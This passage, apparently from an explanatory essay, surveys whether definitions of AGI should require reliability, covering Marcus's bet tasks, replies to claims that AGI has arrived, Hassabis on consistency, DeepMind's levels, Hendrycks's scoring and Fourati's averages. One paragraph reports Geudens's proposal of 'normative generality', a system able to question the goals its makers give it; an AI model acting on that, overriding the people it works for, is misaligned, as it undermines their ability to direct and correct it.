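The letter's case for caution is based on what Marcus calls the long tail. Developers have a lot of data about everyday situations and very little about rare ones, so a system trained on data can look excellent until something unusual happens. His example was a Tesla that drove into a $3 million jet in a mostly empty airport after its owner "summoned" it. People meet unusual situations too, but they can reason about what an unfamiliar object might be. If Marcus is right, a high average test score overstates a system's reliability,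 because the tests contain mostly common cases.

To settle the bet, Marcus listed five things that he predicted AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- watch a film and say accurately what is going on;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters;
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
- reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a description in plain language;
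- turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would win if a single system managed three of them. Within a week other people had raised the stake to $500,000, but Musk had not replied. Marcus has since drawn up a longer list of tasks with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher.

Whether a system meets the criteria in this list depends largely on what "reliably" and "arbitrary" mean, and Marcus gave no number for either. The item on proofs, for example, covers any proof somebody might pick. AGI Society reports that OpenAI used Astra to formalise and verify a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This is far beyond what most people expected in 2022, but it is only one proof. To apply Marcus's test, a judge would have to decide how many proofs to try and how many failures to allow.

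### The replies to the two essays

When Agüera y Arcas and Norvig announced in *Noema* that AGI was already here, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied within about a week. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), they applied the 2022 definition and concluded that current machines did not meet it, "especially not the reliability part". The models of the time couldn't count, multiply five-digit numbers, reliably work out family relationships or follow the rules of chess, and they made things up when asked for a biography.

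Marcus and Davis pointed out that the training data presumably explained each of these activities in full, so ignorance of the rules would not explain the errors. A model could recite the rules of chess and still make illegal moves, which they took as a sign that something was missing from the technology.

They also disputed the claim that the models performed competently at nearly any information task. Their counterexamples included summarising, checking whether a claim is true, reading a full-length book and cross-examining a hostile witness. They gave little weight to good exam results, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how many law exams GPT-4 had trained on.

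Robin Sloan later pointed out that language models gained abilities far beyond their original purpose. Marcus and Davis had already observed that this is common in the history of technology. Engineers developed graphics chips for video games, and people later used them to mine cryptocurrency and train neural networks, but nobody calls a graphics chip an AGI. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because somebody has to write a new program before a graphics chip can do a new job, whereas an LLM can start from a description in plain English, the ability that the *Noema* essay treated as decisive.

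In February 2026, Marcus replied to the *Nature* essay with two researchers in Italy, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi and the behavioural scientist Valerio Capraro. *Nature* printed a short version as a letter, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), and a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, appeared on Marcus's site. The longer version's two main arguments are that Chen and colleagues confuse success on benchmarks with general intelligence, and that they changed the meaning of AGI to make their claim true.

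Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that developers increasingly train models on the benchmarks themselves or on artificial data that closely resembles them. Such models do well under test conditions but get worse when conditions change slightly. The researchers cite medical studies in which models became unstable after minor changes, yet stayed accurate when key information was missing from the question, which suggests that the models were not using that information.

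They also argue that very different processes can produce the same answer. In a 1960s experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among photographs they had never seen, but few would credit the pigeons with abstract reasoning. In a more recent experiment, which Quattrociocchi co-authored, people and LLMs judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions and often reached the same verdict. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently.

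The news experiment is more useful to their case than the pigeons, because it concerns a difference in behaviour that researchers could measure again in newer models. The pigeons support only the general point that the same behaviour can have different causes. Chen and colleagues could accept that and still hold that behaviour is what matters.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down the correct proofs that LLMs had found for some of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, arguing that the proofs mostly recombined existing techniques and that some of the problems were obscure and not especially deep. That argument dated quickly, because nine months later the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a computer-checked AI proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which is neither obscure nor shallow. But this proof is evidence of what models can do at their best, and the complaint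 about reliability concerns how they perform the rest of the time.

### Whether AGI originally meant robustness

Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that the term AGI originally meant "robust, flexible competence" across a wide range of environments and tasks. They rely mainly on a 2014 work by Goertzel and on Legg and Hutter's definition, which they describe as centred on robustness and generalisation.

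People who hold this view are right that an AGI was meant to generalise. Pennachin and Goertzel expected an AGI to get better at new types of problem, and MIRI did not count its hypothetical Kludge AI as an AGI because it might not transfer what it learned to other domains. In a 2025 comment that Marcus quotes, Goertzel said that the people who popularised the term meant a human-like ability to generalise from experience "to very different situations", and that no system built around an LLM came remotely close.

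Legg and Hutter's formula rewards robustness in the sense of succeeding in many different environments. A robust agent can also mean one that doesn't break down now and then, or when conditions change slightly, but the formula lets good results elsewhere make up for such breakdowns.

Legg and Hutter say nothing about reliability in the sense of a low error rate, which seems to have entered the argument through paraphrase. Quattrociocchi and colleagues first describe the original meaning as generality, flexibility, adaptability and the ability to transfer skills to new situations. Later in the article, they give the "original" standards as robustness, reliable generalisation and autonomous pursuit of goals. In Capraro's summary on social media, which New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) reproduces, the original definition rests on "robustness, generalization, and reliability".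 Quattrociocchi and colleagues don't cite the early texts that would have helped them most, which are Gubrud's, with the word "usable", and Nilsson's, with the word "acceptably".

Marcus has better evidence in Legg's 2022 statement that he was happy with Marcus's definition. But Legg said this twenty years after he suggested the term, and his own definitions leave reliability out. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AGI is a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do. In 2023 he required better than typical human performance on virtually all such tasks. Marcus (2023), in *No Virginia AGI is not imminent*, accuses Legg of moving the goalposts. An equally good explanation is that Legg never thought the word "reliability" was essential.

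Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) reaffirmed the importance of robustness. But Marcus co-wrote that paper, and a definition from 2025 is poor evidence of what the term meant in 2002.

The explicit requirement that an AGI be reliably correct dates from 2022, so the people who want it are proposing a change to the definition. They may still be right to propose it, since the early writers never had to decide how many mistakes they would tolerate.

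### What the requirement could demand

People who say that an AGI must be reliable differ in what they require, so a system could satisfy some of them and not others.

The weakest version of this view requires an AGI to be as reliable as people are at each task. The required accuracy might then be 99.999% for one task and 80% for another, depending on how often people get it right. An AGI could still be bad at whatever people are bad at, such as multiplying long numbers in their heads. This is the natural reading of Marcus's 2022 definition.

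François Chollet's criterion, from a post that Marcus quotes, is instead that AGI will have arrived when it is "no longer easy to come up with problems that regular people can solve" without prior training and that are "infeasible for AI models". Legg replied that he had said the same inside DeepMind for at least ten years, adding only that the problems should be cognitive. In 2025, both thought that AI had not reached that point.

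Taken literally, Chollet's criterion doesn't require reliability, because a problem that a model solves nine times out of ten is not infeasible for it. The difference between failing sometimes and failing every time was minor when models always failed some easy problems, but a study from Google DeepMind shows that it now matters a great deal. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models repeatedly on 544 simple questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The best five models could solve every family at least some of the time, but on average they solved only 85.8% of the families consistently.

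Those five models met the letter of Chollet's criterion, since none of the families was beyond them, but they failed about one family in seven under a stricter version that requires them to get easy problems right every time. The results show that someone looking for easy questions that models get wrong could still find hundreds of them in mid-2026. They don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already gotten wrong.

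Chollet also created the ARC-AGI tests, on which Astra has done extremely well. On the latest one, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to AGI Society. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is an AGI. This fits Chollet's criterion, which depends on whether people can still invent new problems rather than on a fixed set of them.

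How reliable a system appears also depends on who tests it. Legg has proposed that a system should first pass a large set of tests of ordinary human cognition. Teams of people with full access to the system would then search for weak points for months and find none, as The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI* reports. This is a strict requirement because a long search can expose even rare errors. If a system fails at random on one easy question in 10,000, a person who asks it 20 questions has about a 0.2% chance of seeing a mistake, while a team that asks a million will see about a hundred.

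Some of Marcus's remarks suggest an absolute standard of reliability. He wrote in 2023 that people are terrible at long arithmetic, but that he would never buy a calculator that was merely better than the best human. He said, "I expect a calculator to be right every time", and he expected the same of an AGI asked to do arithmetic. This goes beyond his own definition, which required only human reliability or better. Legg had complained that some people now wanted to set the bar so high that most humans wouldn't pass it, and the complaint seems fair here.

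The calculator is a good model only for questions that have a settled answer and include all the information needed to find it. No doctor is right every time, because symptoms often fit several diseases. A requirement that an AGI always be correct would therefore have to be limited to things such as arithmetic, the rules of games, and facts in a document the system has just read. The label "artificial generally correct intelligence" is also ambiguous. "Generally correct" can mean usually correct, which current models already are on many kinds of question, or correct across the full range of tasks, which is a much higher bar.

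A system might also qualify if it can identify when it is likely to be wrong. Marcus wrote that an AGI should do what people ask, decline what it can't do, and "have the wisdom to know the difference". Researchers use the term "calibration" for the match between a system's confidence and its accuracy. If a system that would get 80 of 100 questions right declines 18 of the 20 it would get wrong, the user receives 82 answers, of which two are wrong. The error rate drops from 20% to about 2.4% without the system answering any more questions correctly. Such a requirement must also specify how much the system has to attempt, or a system that declined every question would pass.

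In *AGI is missing two kinds of intelligence*, Ben Geudens (2026), who writes for the site Popular AI, extends the idea from a system's answers to its assumptions. He argues that a system can reason perfectly from a false picture of the world, and that greater intelligence then only takes it further in the wrong direction. He wants definitions of AGI to include "epistemic generality", a system's ability to discover that its basic assumptions are false or contradictory and to rebuild its understanding without them. He also wants them to include "normative generality", the ability to question the goals it has been given.

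Epistemic generality would catch errors that an error rate misses, because test writers who share a system's false assumption will mark its wrong answers as right. But epistemic generality does not guarantee few errors, since a system could revise its beliefs constantly and still get many of them wrong. It also seems a strict condition for general intelligence, because plenty of people never revise their basic assumptions. Normative generality is in tension with Marcus's version of reliability. Marcus wants machines that do what people ask, whereas Geudens wants a machine that can tell its makers their goals are foolish, partly because he distrusts the companies and governments that choose those goals.

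### Hassabis on consistency

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and has spent his career trying to build AGI, shares the sceptics' demand for consistency. In an interview published in January 2025, he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that an AGI should have "pretty consistent, robust behavior across the board for all cognitive tasks" (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*).

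He was more specific after OpenAI released GPT-5 later in 2025 and described it as PhD-level. Analytics India Magazine quotes him as saying that chatbots make simple mistakes in school mathematics and counting if a question is worded a certain way, and that this "shouldn't be possible for a true AGI system". On a Google podcast that Firstpost covered, he said that it shouldn't be so easy for an average person to find a trivial flaw. He said that Google's own Gemini could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still make mistakes on high-school problems.

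Hassabis's podcast remark is close to Chollet's criterion, while his phrase "shouldn't be possible" sets a nearly absolute standard. He probably wasn't choosing between them, and interviews are a poor source of exact definitions. He has said repeatedly that consistency is necessary for AGI, but he does not think it is sufficient. At Davos in January 2026, he said that an AGI must have all the cognitive abilities of people, including the ability to produce a theory like Einstein's or a new kind of art like Picasso's, as well as physical skill. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes this definition and agrees with it.

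Hassabis has changed his forecast several times, most recently to two or three years. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026), based on an interview he gave in April, still lists consistency among the things he considers missing, along with continual learning and better memory. He has a commercial reason to deny that a rival such as OpenAI has built an AGI, but his standard also rules out Google's models, and Google's own researchers wrote the exam that measures how far models fall short of it.

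### Reasons for requiring reliability

The practical argument is that nobody can hand work over to a system they can't trust. Suppose a model makes a mistake on one invoice in fifty and gives no sign of which one. Someone has to check all fifty, so the model saves much less work than its 98% accuracy suggests. Kelly and colleagues make the same point about automated, urgent or critical tasks, where people need to be confident of the result before they let the model start. Marcus says that an AGI "should be able to stand on its own two feet", and that LLMs mostly still need a person in the loop.

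A second argument is that errors are evidence of missing understanding. Marcus's example is the puzzle in which someone must ferry several things across a river in a small boat. When a questioner changed the puzzle, models sometimes answered by analogy with the wording of the famous version instead of reasoning about boats and rivers. He concluded that LLMs have "broad, shallow intelligence," meaning that they can attempt almost anything and use the right kind of language for it, but often don't grasp what the words refer to.

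Marcus and his co-authors say that correct answers don't prove understanding, because they can come from memorised patterns, yet they count wrong answers as proof that understanding is absent. This difference in treatment is partly justified. A student who copies the answer to last year's question, including last year's numbers, reveals more about their understanding by that one mistake than by ten correct answers. But people who understand subtraction still get sums wrong when they are tired, so a mistake doesn't always show a lack of understanding.

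The DeepMind exam helps distinguish the two kinds. A model that didn't understand a task should fail it every time or succeed only by luck. The best models could solve every family of questions, but not consistently, which looks more like carelessness than ignorance. Of the wrong answers, 73% concerned visual perception, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than with text. Poor visual perception is a serious defect in a worker, but people don't normally treat it as a lack of understanding. The results therefore count somewhat against Marcus's claim that the models' understanding is shallow, at least for the best models, though they support his complaint about reliability.

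The remaining argument is that a loose definition benefits AI companies. Marcus warned in 2023 against lowering the standard "just so that big tech can prematurely declare victory", and Hassabis said at Davos that AGI shouldn't become a marketing term. The worry is reasonable, because when Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or probably had, neither specified a definition or a test, as AGI Society notes. But an exact definition without a reliability clause would also prevent vague claims. Critics have interests too. Marcus, for example, has staked money and much of his reputation on AGI being some way off, so he benefits from a demanding definition.

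### Intelligence and usefulness

The main objection to a reliability requirement is that it confuses intelligence with usefulness. A brilliant mathematician who forgets appointments and drops minus signs would make a bad accountant, because an employer needs someone who can be trusted without close supervision, but nobody would say that the mathematician lacks general intelligence. People also credit one another with general intelligence without first measuring error rates. Chen and colleagues similarly argue, in a passage that Daily Nous quotes, that people do this on much weaker evidence than LLMs have already supplied.

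The objection succeeds against the practical argument and the argument about sellers. Both give reasons to care about reliability, and perhaps to reserve the term AGI for reliable systems, but neither shows that an unreliable system is unintelligent.

This argument is weaker against the idea that being able to do something at all requires some reliability. Suppose someone answers 100 yes-or-no questions about Portuguese grammar. If they get 52 right, they don't know Portuguese grammar, because guessing would do about as well. If they get 85 right, they know a good deal of it, though not enough to work as a proofreader. Somewhere between those scores, more reliability stops being evidence of ability and mainly affects what work the person can do. A definition of AGI that requires enough reliability to show ability is still about intelligence, while one that requires 99.999% on everything is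 mostly about usefulness.

Requiring a system to solve a problem however it is worded is easier to defend as part of general intelligence than requiring it never to slip on repeated attempts. Somebody who solves a puzzle on Monday and slips on it on Tuesday has probably understood it, while somebody who can solve it only in the textbook's wording, and fails when the farmer is changed to a nurse, probably hasn't. Marcus's river-crossing example illustrates the first requirement, and his calculator, which has to be right every time, illustrates the second.

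People who want a high bar for reliability can still say that AGI was never only a scientific term. Gubrud wanted a word for machines that could take over military and industrial work, and Nilsson proposed testing machines by whether they could do human jobs. If the term is meant to mark the point at which machines can do people's work without supervision, usefulness is part of its meaning and the objection fails. The disagreement is then about the term's purpose, which measurement can't resolve.

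### When the failures disappear

Several of the failures that Marcus and Davis named in 2023 have disappeared or become rare. Long multiplication is the clearest case, if only because a model can now use a calculator. Only three of the 136 families in the DeepMind exam concern basic arithmetic. The exam began with questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the small number is consistent with arithmetic mistakes having become hard to find, though it also depends on how many arithmetic questions were written. Counting has improved less, at least in pictures, as the coffee mugs show. Neither proofs in number theory nor the exam's headline scores can show whether models now always follow the rules of chess.

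Ethan Mollick, a management professor who tests new models as they come out, thinks the models' weaknesses have changed in kind. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Anthropic's latest model "almost" AGI, by which he means nearly as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. The model still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, but he says this unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". The DeepMind exam, which came out two weeks later, consists entirely of simple errors. Both accounts can be right if such errors have become rare enough that a heavy user seldom notices them but are still common enough for a team of researchers to collect.

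The loss of these examples does not refute Marcus's definition, because he gave multiplication and chess as evidence that the systems of 2023 were less reliable than people. If a future model makes no more mistakes than people do, it would count as reliable under his definition, and he could fairly cite a new failure against it only if people avoid that failure.

The explanation that went with the examples has held up less well. In 2022 Marcus thought that AGI would require moving past a heavy dependence on deep learning, the method behind LLMs, and in 2023 he and Davis thought it likely that AI was "at least a few paradigm shifts away". But if more training, longer reasoning and a calculator were enough to remove a mistake, the mistake didn't show that a new method was needed. Marcus might answer that developers have patched particular examples without fixing the underlying fault. He noted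 in 2025 that the specific failures kept changing, perhaps because companies responded to the ones that critics had publicised. This can be tested with new questions of the same kind, most of them kept private. Kelly and colleagues wrote such a set and released only about a fifth of it, and the best models still answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. Patching famous examples can't explain most of that success, though it may explain why the remaining failures are seldom the ones that Marcus and Davis described in 2023.

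## The view that AGI comes in degrees

Marcus and Chen disagree about whether current LLMs are AGI, but both treat it as a yes-or-no question. Other researchers prefer to rate a system's progress toward AGI with a level or a score. Unreliable work then lowers the system's rating instead of settling whether it is AGI, and the size of the drop depends on how the researchers combine the results.

### Google DeepMind's levels

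*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), usually known as "Levels of AGI", borrowed the idea of levels from the car industry's scale for self-driving vehicles. Legg was a co-author. The paper rates a system on two dimensions. Generality is the range of tasks the system can do, and is either narrow or general. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people, and has five levels, plus a level 0 for tools that don't use AI.

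| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, which moved simulated blocks on typed commands | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | none |
| 4. Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | none |
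| 5. Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold | none |

The percentiles refer to people who have the relevant skill. Morris and colleagues would compare a system's written English only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English, so the 50th percentile is a higher bar than the median of all adults. A general system's level is the highest one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. A Competent AGI could therefore be Superhuman at some tasks and below Competent at a few others. It would not need a body, but it would need to be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help.

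In September 2023 they rated the leading LLMs as Emerging AGI. The models were Competent at short essays and simple code, but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and tasks that required factual accuracy. The 2025 version of the paper keeps this assessment, although mathematics has since become one of the things LLMs do best.

The scale explains part of the dispute over whether AGI has arrived. Morris and colleagues put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's idea of AGI at the Emerging level, Legg's at Competent and the one in OpenAI's Charter at Exceptional. Two people could agree about what a machine can do but disagree about whether to call it AGI, because they attach the name to different levels. Morris and colleagues disagree with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's *Noema* essay, however. They argue that generality has to come with performance, and that an LLM which can write code or do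 mathematics but is "not reliably correct" doesn't perform well enough yet.

The paper does not specify exactly what share of tasks a system must perform well. Its definition requires a given level on "most" tasks, and elsewhere it accepts a system that passes the majority of a benchmark. But it also describes the required share as likely to be very high, though probably below 100%, since individual people are not consistent across all tasks either. A system that reached the Competent level on 60% of tasks would qualify if a majority were enough, but probably not if the share had to be very high.

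Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade breadth as well. The fourth level of their scale is success across most human cognitive domains. This fixes a weakness in the DeepMind scale, which was meant to replace a yes-or-no question but still classes systems as either general or not.

### Average or consistent performance

A Competent system does at least as well as half of skilled adults, but Morris and colleagues don't specify whether this refers to its average work or the standard it meets nearly every time. Suppose examiners mark summaries of legal documents out of 100, and the median skilled adult gets about 70 every time. A system gets 90 on eight summaries out of ten and 10 on the other two, because it invents a clause in each. It would count as Competent by its average score of 74, but not by the standard it meets nearly every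 time.

The system averages 74, which is higher than the median adult's average, and it would win 80% of contests against that adult. But it scores 10 under a measure with a floor, like Majumdar's, that allows failure on at most one summary in ten, and nearly every skilled adult does better. Depending on the measure, the system could be rated Competent or worse than a beginner on the same set of marks.

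*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, describes the percentiles as minimum performance thresholds. The minimum applies across tasks, so it doesn't set a standard for consistency over repeated attempts at the same task. The phrase "not reliably correct" is better evidence that Morris and colleagues had consistency in mind.

Their ratings suggest otherwise. They rated DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw. It sometimes produced illegible text and hands with the wrong number of fingers, but those faults only kept it from the next level. They also list incorrect execution of tasks among the risks of Emerging and Competent AGI, and expect Expert AGI to reduce it, so a Competent AGI can evidently still make enough mistakes to be a hazard. It seems more natural to read the percentiles as referring to typical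 or average work, with frequent errors lowering a system's rating.

A later Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also treats progress toward AGI as a matter of degree. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. A system and a sample of people would do the same tasks, ideally kept private, and the results would form a profile showing what percentage of the people the system beats in each faculty.

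Burnell and colleagues note that a system may produce "wildly different results" when it repeats a task. They treat this variation as noise, one of several sources of uncertainty about the system's true score. That is reasonable for estimating an average, but more testing reduces the uncertainty without making the system more consistent. After 10,000 legal summaries, the examiners would know the erratic system's average to within a point, but the system would still ruin one summary in five.

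They are much stricter about gaps between faculties. They give no total, and they consider a system to have a significant cognitive weakness if it falls below the human median in even one faculty. But they compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, not with skilled adults. Most people in that sample have never learned to program, so a system could beat the median at programming and still be far from Competent on the 2023 scale.

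Burnell and colleagues illustrate their profiles with hypothetical systems. They think existing tests are not good enough to rate real ones and have large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, they also launched a public competition to build the missing tests.

### A score out of 100

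Hendrycks and colleagues gave real systems a score. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, they use Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. Psychologists developed the theory by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together, and most major IQ tests now follow it. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten domains from the theory and gave each a weight of 10%. They left out six physical or sensory abilities (*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, 2026), so smell and touch don't count.

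They then adapted tests that psychologists give to people. In one of these, the person sorts cards by an unexplained rule and has to work it out from being told "right" or "wrong" after each card. The scores for two OpenAI models, out of 10 in each domain, were as follows.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
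| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, so the 57% figure applies to the AI of 2025, not to Astra or its rivals.

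The test covers hallucination under long-term memory retrieval, which is worth ten points. Six are for fluency, such as listing many uses for a pencil, and four are for accuracy. One sample question is about the key strategy with which Napoleon won his South African campaign, and a good answer points out that he never fought there. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got none of the four accuracy points because they hallucinated frequently. Their scores therefore show no progress on hallucination, though there may have been some that was too small to earn a point.

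Hendrycks and colleagues, including Marcus, reserve the name AGI for a score of 100%. A system that did everything else perfectly but still hallucinated would score 96%, so it wouldn't be an AGI. Four points looks like very little for a fault that critics consider disqualifying, but the low weight only makes such a system appear closer to AGI. Systems also lose points for errors in the other nine domains, since a wrong answer in arithmetic counts against them whether or not anyone calls it a hallucination.

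This makes the definition stricter than it sounds. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, not just someone with a degree. Few people would get full marks in calculus, musical judgement and European history, so most well-educated adults would fall short of 100%, even though the definition uses the well-educated adult as its standard. Chen and colleagues would object that this requires more of a machine than of an individual person.

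The definition is less strict about consistency. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, and anyone can test a system and decide whether it has solved the tasks. They advise testers to rephrase questions, mainly to catch models that have trained on the test. Rephrasing would expose a system that depends on a particular wording, but not necessarily one that makes random errors. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that whoever applies the definition can still choose how to adapt the tests, weight the domains and combine the results.

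Researchers also disagree about whether to test a model with its tools. A model that looks up Napoleon's campaigns online will hallucinate less, but Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a strength covers for a weakness. They want to know what the model can recall by itself. Burnell and colleagues would generally test the whole system with its built-in tools, because that is what users get and outsiders may not be able to separate the parts. They admit that tools can spoil a memory test, and they want people who take the same test to have the same tools. For a reliability requirement, testing the whole system seems right if the aim is to find out whether somebody can trust its work, though the model's unaided recall matters more for comparing its mind with ours.

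### What an average hides

A high total score can hide a complete failure in one ability. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but 0% on long-term memory storage, and so would have a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the full profile of scores.

A system's overall score can depend heavily on how its domain scores are combined. For example, a hypothetical system that scores 82% in all ten domains and another that scores 91% in nine domains and 1% in the tenth both have an arithmetic mean of 82%. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores' product, is 82% for the first system but only 58% for the second. The minimum is 82% for the first and 1% for the second.

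The choice of average also affects what counts as progress. Raising the uneven system's worst score from 1% to 10% increases its arithmetic mean by 0.9 points and its geometric mean from 58% to 73%. Raising one of its good scores from 91% to 100% adds the same 0.9 points to the arithmetic mean but only about half a point to the geometric mean.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, so strength in one shouldn't make up for failure in another. Fourati uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p:

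M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores reduce even more. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati's measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. The even system scores 82% on this measure, and the uneven one scores about 51%.

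On this measure, GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 drops from 58%, an earlier figure for its total, to 24%. The same method shows that averaging can hide hallucination. In memory retrieval, GPT-5 got 40% because it was fluent, even though it scored zero on accuracy. A weighted geometric mean of its fluency and accuracy scores is 0.3%.

Fourati is right that an arithmetic mean overstates the ability of uneven systems, but the exact figures don't deserve much weight. A geometric mean is zero whenever any score is zero, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing the zero with 1% would have given about 39%, although a one-point difference in one domain hardly matters to a user. Fourati also observes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning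 test on which two versions of the model got about 18% and 10%. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no fixed relation to each other.

The principle also leads to an absurd result. A deaf person would score close to zero on auditory processing, so a geometric mean or a minimum would put their general intelligence close to zero. Some gaps are compatible with general intelligence, so anyone who sets a floor has to justify it separately for each domain, which is fairly easy for reasoning and much harder for hearing.

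Neither kind of average of domain scores measures reliability over repeated attempts. If the even system scores 82% in each domain because it fails at random on 18% of questions, Fourati's measure rates it as perfectly balanced. It would still be wrong nearly one time in five, and users could not avoid the errors by keeping to certain subjects. The uneven system might be easier to work with if users know which domain to avoid.

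### Jagged AGI

Users often don't know where the weak spots are. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes generative AI's flaws as local and opaque, since a small change in a question's wording, length or formatting can turn a good answer into a bad one. It cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks and made their work worse on others that looked similar. So a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively.

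In April 2025, after Cowen had called o3 AGI, Ethan Mollick proposed the term "jagged AGI" for systems with this unevenness. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 are superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, but so unreliable that it often takes human expertise to find out where they work. Given the problems of defining AGI, Mollick didn't know whether the models qualified, but he thought "jagged AGI" was a credible description.

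Mollick tried a brainteaser that the AI often got wrong. In the text that Neon Vagabond's *On Jagged AGI* reproduces, he argues that these failures don't cancel its success on much harder brainteasers. He is surely right about capability, because failing one puzzle can't undo a correct solution to another. But the failures do affect how far someone should trust the AI's next answer.

Mollick (2025), in *The Shape of AI*, later explained that jaggedness can matter so much in practice because even a very capable AI can't automate a whole process if it fails at one critical step. Suppose a job requires all ten domains in turn, the steps are independent, and each invented system's score in a domain is its chance of getting that step right. The even system then finishes the job about 14% of the time and the uneven one about 0.4% of the time. If each job requires only one domain, and all ten are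 equally common, both systems succeed 82% of the time. The geometric mean is therefore the better guide to work with many linked steps, and the arithmetic mean is the better guide to a mixture of separate tasks.

"Jagged AGI" describes the models of 2025 well, but it can't be used to decide whether a system qualifies as AGI. "Enough areas" doesn't specify how many, and nearly every AI system is better at some things than at others. Both sides can also claim Mollick's support, since one can stress "AGI" and the other "jagged".

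### Minimal AGI

The Decoder reports that Legg's scale has three stages. A "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. A "full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. The third stage, artificial superintelligence, goes beyond full AGI. Legg expected full AGI to arrive three to six years after minimal AGI.

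The word "minimal" refers to how much of human ability the system covers, and doesn't mean that Legg would tolerate frequent mistakes. A minimal AGI's failures would have to be hard to find, even in his months-long search for weak points. A system that couldn't compose a decent symphony could still qualify, but not if it kept miscounting coffee mugs. On this scale, a system could meet a strict reliability requirement long before it matched the best human minds.

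In September 2026 Legg said it was premature to declare AGI achieved and he was comfortable with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. In November, after a run of scientific results that included the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he raised his estimate of the chance that it would arrive before 2028 to 65%, Inc. Russia reported. His definition, however, concerns everyday tasks, which no longer seem easier for AI than scientific work.

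Hassabis, who like Legg is a founder of Google DeepMind, sets a different bar. His definition, as Marcus quotes it, includes coming up with new physics and new genres of art, and is roughly Legg's full AGI with physical skill added. Google DeepMind could therefore build what Legg calls minimal AGI, and Hassabis could still truthfully deny that it had built an AGI.

### Whether degrees answer the public's question

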